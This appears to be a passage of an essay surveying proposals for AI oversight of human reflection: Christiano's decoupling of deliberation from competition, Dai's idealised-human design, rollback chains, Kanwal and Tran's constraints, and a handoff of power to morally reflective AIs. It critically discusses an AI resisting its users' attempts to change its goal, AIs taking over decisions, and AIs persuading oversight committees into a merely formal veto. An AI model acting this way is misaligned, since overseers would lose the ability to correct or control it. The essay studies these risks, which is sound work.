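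An expiry date limits how long a past decision can bind someone, which addresses the survey respondents' worry about outdated directives. The Dutch law requires a maximum duration for this reason, and an overseer's mandate should have one too. Rost's historical model is the Roman dictator, who received emergency powers for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies, so a mandate should lapse unless somebody renews it. A person who has lived under an overseer for years may want to renew the mandate partly because of how the overseer has shaped her, and she could decide more freely after some months without the overseer.

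Having several overseers reduces the damage that any one of them can do. Suppose each of three wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate changes and correctly blocks 80% of manipulative ones, and that they make their mistakes independently. If an intervention requires two of the three to agree, they wrongly block only

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of legitimate changes, and they catch about 90% of the manipulative ones. If companies built all three from the same model, however, they might make the same mistakes, and the figures would return to 10% and 80%. Independent overseers would also disagree more often. When they gave Marta conflicting accounts of why she was changing, she or someone she trusted would have to understand both well enough to choose between them, and for systems far beyond human ability Rost's problem would return.

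## Can oversight protect reflection without steering it?

Rights of exit and appeal restrain an overseer that already has the power to limit what people value. Some researchers would rather not create that power. In most of their proposals, AI systems protect the conditions in which people reflect and let them reach their own conclusions. In one proposal, AIs take over the reflecting because they might do it better. Somebody still has to judge when reflection has gone wrong, and whoever does can influence its conclusions.

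### AIs that compete while people deliberate

Christiano wants to separate deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, campaigning for office and fighting wars. He worries that competition changes people's values by turning people into the kind who win fights and by spreading the ideologies that are easiest to pick up. AI may speed competition up so much that people have little time to think about where it leads.

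People could pause competition until they know what they want. Christiano thinks this would be very hard, since they would have to halt wars and any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. He suggests "decoupling" instead, where AI systems compete on people's behalf and shield them from the effects of competition.

Suppose Marta's AI invests her savings, keeps her safe and deals with the advertisers and campaigners who want her attention. It builds up money and influence that she could use for any purpose. After ten years she decides what she thinks about war, and only then tells the AI how to use that money and influence. She never needed the job at the ministry to keep up with her neighbours, so she didn't spend years among colleagues who took rearmament for granted.

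Under this arrangement, Marta judges her own conclusions, and she can easily revise a mistaken one until she acts on it. But the arrangement works only if AIs do what their owners want. If nobody can control the most competitive AIs, people will have to choose between falling behind and empowering AIs that later compete with them.

Persuasion is harder to deal with, as Christiano accepts. People learn from one another and resolve disputes by talking, but in the same conversations one side can filter the facts or play on the other's fears. Marta's AI would have to tell legitimate persuasion from manipulation, and none of the tests for manipulation does this reliably. She and her opponents could deliberate separately for many years, but then they couldn't learn from each other, and either side might be hostile by the time they met again. They could also agree early on not to manipulate each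 other, or later show each other how they reached their views. Christiano expects all of this to be messy and doubts that complete separation is possible.

Even fair rules would favour some views. If people's AIs block advertisements and shouting matches, people with large advertising budgets lose influence, and so do people whose views are most persuasive when shouted. Both groups would have a reason to resist decoupling while they still had the advantage.

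Competition may also finish before deliberation does. As long as neither Marta nor an arms manufacturer knows who will end up more powerful, both have a reason to agree to treat each other decently. Once the manufacturer's AI has made him a thousand times richer, he no longer has that reason. Christiano suggests that they could agree not to look at the result, or to divide resources later according to a prediction of what they would have agreed to without seeing it. He admits these ideas are strange. He imagined people deliberating for ten years or perhaps a generation, but concedes in the comments that they may not have that long.

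### Does competition also correct people?

Christiano also worries that his proposal could shield communities from the consequences of reasoning badly. A community whose members reason badly will usually misjudge the world, fall behind and lose influence. But if an AI guards the community's share regardless, its members can go on reasoning badly with the same resources as everyone else. The only remedy might be to wait for them to start reasoning better.

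Dai thinks this could be the normal case. In his view, good habits of reasoning spread from the European Enlightenment largely because societies that had them conquered others, or because others adopted them to avoid conquest and to live as well as those societies did. People also use beliefs as signals, so standards of reasoning can drift like fashions. Competition may have selected the standards that happened to work, and without it nothing obvious would stop the drift. Another comment in the discussion raises a problem of motive. People now think and argue partly to gain status, allies and careers, and it is unclear why they would keep doing so carefully once AIs were competing on their behalf.

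Christiano replies that he sees little evidence of permanent decline in places where people are secure and live well, and that violence and insecure property seem essential to many of the bad cases. Dai concedes that he has no direct evidence of it, but points to people close to him who became certain that a US presidential election had been stolen, and whom he couldn't talk out of it. They came to believe this in a world full of competition, so the example shows that people get stuck but doesn't show that competition frees them.

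Christiano and Dai also give rough estimates of the problem's size, though neither derives his figures from data. Christiano guesses that people will lose about 10% of the future's potential value through failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through failures that are harder to avoid. He thinks competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second, so on his figures it would prevent a loss of around five percentage points. Dai thinks people could easily lose more than half of all potential value through bad deliberation, but he doesn't estimate how much of that loss competition would prevent.

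Competition probably corrects factual mistakes better than moral ones, as the success of slave societies suggests. People might be able to keep the useful part of competition. Christiano suggests that a careful group would look for choices that would make it lose in open competition and ask whether it stands by them anyway. Countries could also compete to be good places to live.

Christiano thinks the main danger is that people will lock in a poor view, so he is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI will make possible. For example, a man certain of his faith could have his AI screen his messages this year, but couldn't order it to do so forever. Christiano rightly calls such restrictions paternalistic, and somebody would have to decide which commitments to forbid. But they only stop people from preventing their own later changes of mind, so they are among the easiest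 forms of oversight to defend.

### Following people as they would be in safer conditions

If protection from manipulation fails, the AI is left taking orders from someone whose values an outsider has already changed. Dai has proposed a hybrid design for this case, in which the AI would ultimately answer to idealised people, such as detailed computer copies of human brains living in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. They would have company, no powerful outsider could manipulate them, and they would meet new situations only when they felt ready.

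Running such copies would take far too much computing power at first. So Dai would give the AI a goal defined by what the idealised people would conclude, and hint that it can pursue this goal by learning from real people. If the real people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out the idealised conclusions itself. Dai would have it protect itself from the start, including by resisting any attempt by real people to change its ultimate goal. If it waited for people to start contradicting one another, it could miss corruption that pushed everyone in the same direction.

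One commenter objected that people who have lived through something often judge it better than people who have only thought about it. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he tried it himself. Dai persuaded the commenter by replying that the idealised people can choose such experiences too, once they have worked out how to do so safely.

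The idealised people may also go astray by concluding that they are living in a simulation and behaving differently as a result, or by looking after themselves instead of the real people they were meant to represent. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about making people far more intelligent, points out a deeper problem with safe environments: a generation raised without war will value many things differently, so removing war is itself a way of editing its values. Gloor's comfortable house by the lake had the same problem.

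Dai's own warning that isolation harms moral development applies here too. A virtual community provides company, but someone has to choose its members, and that choice could influence the outcome as much as any argument.

The design also makes mistakes very hard to undo. An AI that resists corrupted people will resist people who are trying to correct it if it can't tell them apart. Say that the AI predicts an idealised Marta's answer to a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, while the real Marta gives that answer 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the real Marta is right is

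$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%.$$

So even an AI that was clearly better than Marta at this would wrongly overrule her in almost a third of their disagreements. If it were only as good as she is, it would be wrong in half of them. It would be reasonable to warn her based on its prediction, but in Dai's design the prediction is a reason to disregard her.

### Small steps with a way back

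A person could approach an idealised self gradually, approving each step, instead of asking an AI to predict that distant self. The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to reveal truthfully what it knows) sketches a formal version. Someone who can't evaluate a distant future passes the question to a slightly wiser version of herself. That version passes it to another, and the AI eventually acts on the judgement of the last one in the chain. Each version needs honest answers about the next before trusting her.

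Christiano hopes humanity will change in a similar way in real life. He writes that the kinds of moral change people know and trust involve talking, refining norms and raising new generations. He would have people remove what they dislike about themselves piece by piece, even if technology could change them overnight.

But approving each step isn't enough, as the case of Gandhi and the murder pills shows. Small risks also add up. If each step carries a 1% chance of corruption that nobody notices, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one corruption in 100 steps is

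$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A reviewer who catches and reverses nine corruptions in ten reduces the risk to 0.1% a step, and the total to about 10%.

If each version of a mind reviews only the next one, a corrupted version that slips through becomes the reviewer for what follows. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests keeping an earlier version to examine the changed mind, with the power to undo the change. The commenter would also replace small parts one at a time, and thinks the scheme works much better if the changed mind stays honest about what it has become. Several versions could share the reviewing, with an old one reporting to a more recent one that can still restart its own future development.

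The earlier version has not been through the changes it is reviewing, so it doesn't share their corruption, but it also understands less and less of what it reviews. If it reviewed the first 50 steps well and was useless for the other 50, the total risk would be about 42%. The commenter thinks someone must be able to rewrite the whole arrangement, because otherwise it will eventually become a broken formality. But whoever can rewrite it can also abolish the review.

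A reviewer can steer the process as well as protect it. If the reviewer reverses one good step in twenty at random, Marta loses some time and tries again. If the reviewer reverses every step that makes Marta less strict about violence, she can never become less strict, however good her reasons are. An earlier self acting as reviewer is likely to make the second mistake, because she judges by the values the later self is leaving behind. Rollback would therefore give the young Marta the veto that Pettigrew's account denies her.

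The commenter was thinking of minds that can be copied, such as people uploaded to computers, and admits that rolling back a change might mean terminating the version that has it. Nobody can restore an earlier version of Marta today, but her assistant could keep recordings of her explaining her views at twenty-six and play them before she makes an irreversible decision. She would then hear her earlier arguments without being forced back to her earlier views.

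### Limits on how preferences form

A system could also regulate its influence on people without relying on copies or predicted selves. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form their preferences partly through using technology, so an AI can't avoid influencing them. They treat alignment as the problem of controlling how that influence unfolds over time.

Their model builds on the one by Carroll and colleagues in which a person's reward function can change. It separates her beliefs from her preferences and divides the preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It also separates what the AI does from how designers have it present options, since both can change a person. The system then tries to improve her well-being within five constraints:

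| Constraint | Requirement | What designers still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much over the period | How to measure conflict, and how much to allow |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end of the period, she doesn't wish too strongly that things had gone differently | When the period ends, and how to find out |
| Bounded influence | The system doesn't move her preferences too far from a baseline | The baseline, the distance measure and two limits |
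| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences don't grow, on average | Which beliefs count, and what evidence is good enough |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | How to measure options while she is changing |

The constraints partly make up for one another's weaknesses. If a system converts someone to a conspiracy theory, she may have coherent views and be glad of the change, but she has more false beliefs than before and has moved far from the baseline. Epistemic integrity covers only factual errors, so applying it doesn't require the system to judge moral disagreements such as the one about pacifism.

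For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences $\theta_t$ under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B.$$

Here $d$ is a distance, $B$ is a total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is meant to limit how fast preferences shift. As written, though, $\delta_{\max}$ limits the size of the gap at each moment, not how fast it opens. With a limit of 0.2, the system could open a gap of 0.2 overnight but could never open one of 0.3, even over thirty years. A lasting gap also keeps using up the budget. A gap of 0.1 uses 10 units in 100 days and 100 units in 1,000 days, so an assistant that gave someone a permanent love of music would eventually exceed the budget.

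The formula also misses some influence because it averages a person's possible futures before measuring the distance. Suppose someone gives nonviolence a weight of 0.5 and would keep it there without the system. If the system has an even chance of moving her to 0.1 or to 0.9, her expected weight is still 0.5 and the measured influence is zero, although she is certain to change a great deal. Measuring the distance in each future and then averaging would detect this, but it would also count ordinary random variation as influence. These faults look fixable, and a first simulation would probably reveal them.

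Kanwal and Tran report no simulation or experiment. They present the model as a sketch and list its layers, distances, limits and baseline as open questions. Measuring preferences is also difficult because asking about them can change them. They cite the finding that people are more willing to choose a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the odds are the same. An overseer that kept checking Marta's values would have to count its own questions as influence.

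Designers could steer people mainly through their choice of baseline. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing how a pupil develops with how she would have developed under a human tutor. They also say that a life without intervention is not an adequate baseline when it would lead to addiction, discrimination or violence, and that a system may then have to intervene. Once it does, it is no longer neutral about which preferences people end up with. A government that regarded pacifism as a danger to the country could describe Marta's original values as the harmful ones.

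If the system makes a mistake, nothing in the model reverses it. Empowerment is the closest thing to a safeguard, since someone who still has options may be able to recover. It is sensible to put stronger constraints on systems with more influence, and regulators could do this without the formulas. A companion that remembers ten years of conversation would then face much stricter rules than a search box.

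### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect

All these proposals let people's values determine the future. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues against this. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions and to change their own values in response to moral argument.

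His three reasons are that designers could make AIs more virtuous than people, that AIs will be more intelligent, and that they will decide faster when technology is changing quickly. He also thinks that nearly all the value of the future depends on answering moral questions that philosophers have not settled, such as whether it is better to create a vast number of barely happy beings or fewer very happy ones. People rarely study such questions, and he expects them to ignore an AI that tells them the answer, much as most people now ignore the suffering of wild animals.

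He would hand over power only to AIs that meet six conditions. They must be aligned, good at philosophy, unwilling to lock in their current values, consistent in their preferences, intelligent enough for the decisions they would make, and tested first on less important decisions, such as running a company. Before the full handover, people would consult AI when making major decisions.

His conclusion depends heavily on how he compares possible futures. He guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the best world's value, and that an unguided world would have less than 10% of the compromise world's value. If the best world is worth 100 points, the unguided one is worth less than 1. A handover with a 2% chance of the best world would be worth the risk if failure meant a future worth nothing. But if failure meant a future worth minus 100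 points, the chance of success would have to exceed 50%. The six conditions are supposed to make success likely, but nobody knows how likely.

One worry is that AI rule would disempower humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds will probably be digital, so keeping humans in charge might deprive far more beings of a say than it protects. He also suggests a deal in which people keep control of the solar system and AIs control the rest of the universe. And he thinks democracy may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. One reader adds that most people already have little influence over their government yet still run their own lives, and might continue to do so under AI rule.

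People might hate what the AIs conclude. He answers that human values will drift a long way anyway unless somebody locks them in, which would be worse, so the future will look alien either way. He thinks that if there are moral truths, people have reason to follow them even when they are surprising. If there are none, the AIs should pursue a compromise between the views people would hold after ideal reflection. If half would favour one view, 30% another and 20% a third, the AIs would decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions. But those proportions may depend on how people reflect.

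### Replies to the handover

The most serious objection is that nobody may be able to tell whether the AIs are reflecting well. One reader asks why an aligned AI would adopt a morality that differs greatly from ours. Designers could perhaps align it to find out what is right. But if it then reached a shocking conclusion, people would have no independent way to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or gone wrong.

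Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, proposes surveying philosophers and building benchmarks to check that AIs are good at philosophy, then asking the AIs whether moral truths exist. In a Forethought podcast about the essay, he and the researcher Fin Moorhouse also discuss having AIs design the tests, and training AIs on different standards of reasoning to see whether they converge. Moorhouse doubts that AIs can evaluate themselves well enough for this. They also consider the opposite danger, that people will train AIs out of any moral conclusion that seems weird and so lock in something mediocre. In that case the AIs would look reflective while their trainers steered them. In Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, a sequel to the essay, Adelstein gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

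Another commenter gives an example of reflection that succeeds by its own standards and still goes badly for people. AIs might conclude that each agent should care only about itself and cooperate with other powerful agents. They would then treat one another well and have no reason to look after humans.

Even AIs that reflected perfectly could fall under someone's control, because states and companies can rewrite an AI's mind in ways they can't rewrite a person's. One reader fears that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait until people had handed them power, and then take control of every institution at once. Adelstein replies that AIs controlled by a company presumably wouldn't be virtuous. But this doesn't resolve the worry, because the company could take control after the AIs had passed every test. His proposal that AIs from several companies must agree on a plan is a better defence,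 though it would fail if the companies conspired or their models shared the same flaw.

He compares letting people keep a veto over the AIs to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. The comparison assumes what is in dispute. Everyone agrees what counts as winning at chess, and Carlsen's results prove that he is good at it, but people might use a veto precisely because they disagree with the AIs about the aim. If the handover comes early, he would let people take power back through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. In the podcast, he and Moorhouse consider whether people should instead make the handover permanent.

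Overseers can also keep a formal veto that no longer limits what an AI does. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), distinguishes trusting AIs with enough power to betray us from letting them make the decisions. In one of his scenarios, an AI negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the human oversight committee raises no objection. Whenever the committee objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why the objection was wrong, and the members came to agree. But in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, so the members' change of mind is weak evidence that they had been wrong. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* adds that a president who makes every decision personally but relies on AI-written briefings may have handed over nearly as much.

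Marta could end up in the same position on a smaller scale. Her assistant might never overrule her, but if it chose what she read about every war and talked her out of each doubt, her right to decide would mean little. She would need to read some sources it didn't select and argue with some people who didn't use it.

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers how a large handover of power to AIs might end. The AIs could discover that they were misaligned and be honest enough to hand power back, or they could notice bad values spreading among them and hand it back before they were affected. The essay argues that this is likely enough that people should not dismantle their own institutions in the meantime. People would also have to keep using those institutions for real decisions, because a parliament that had spent fifty years approving an AI's proposals might no longer know how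 to write its own.
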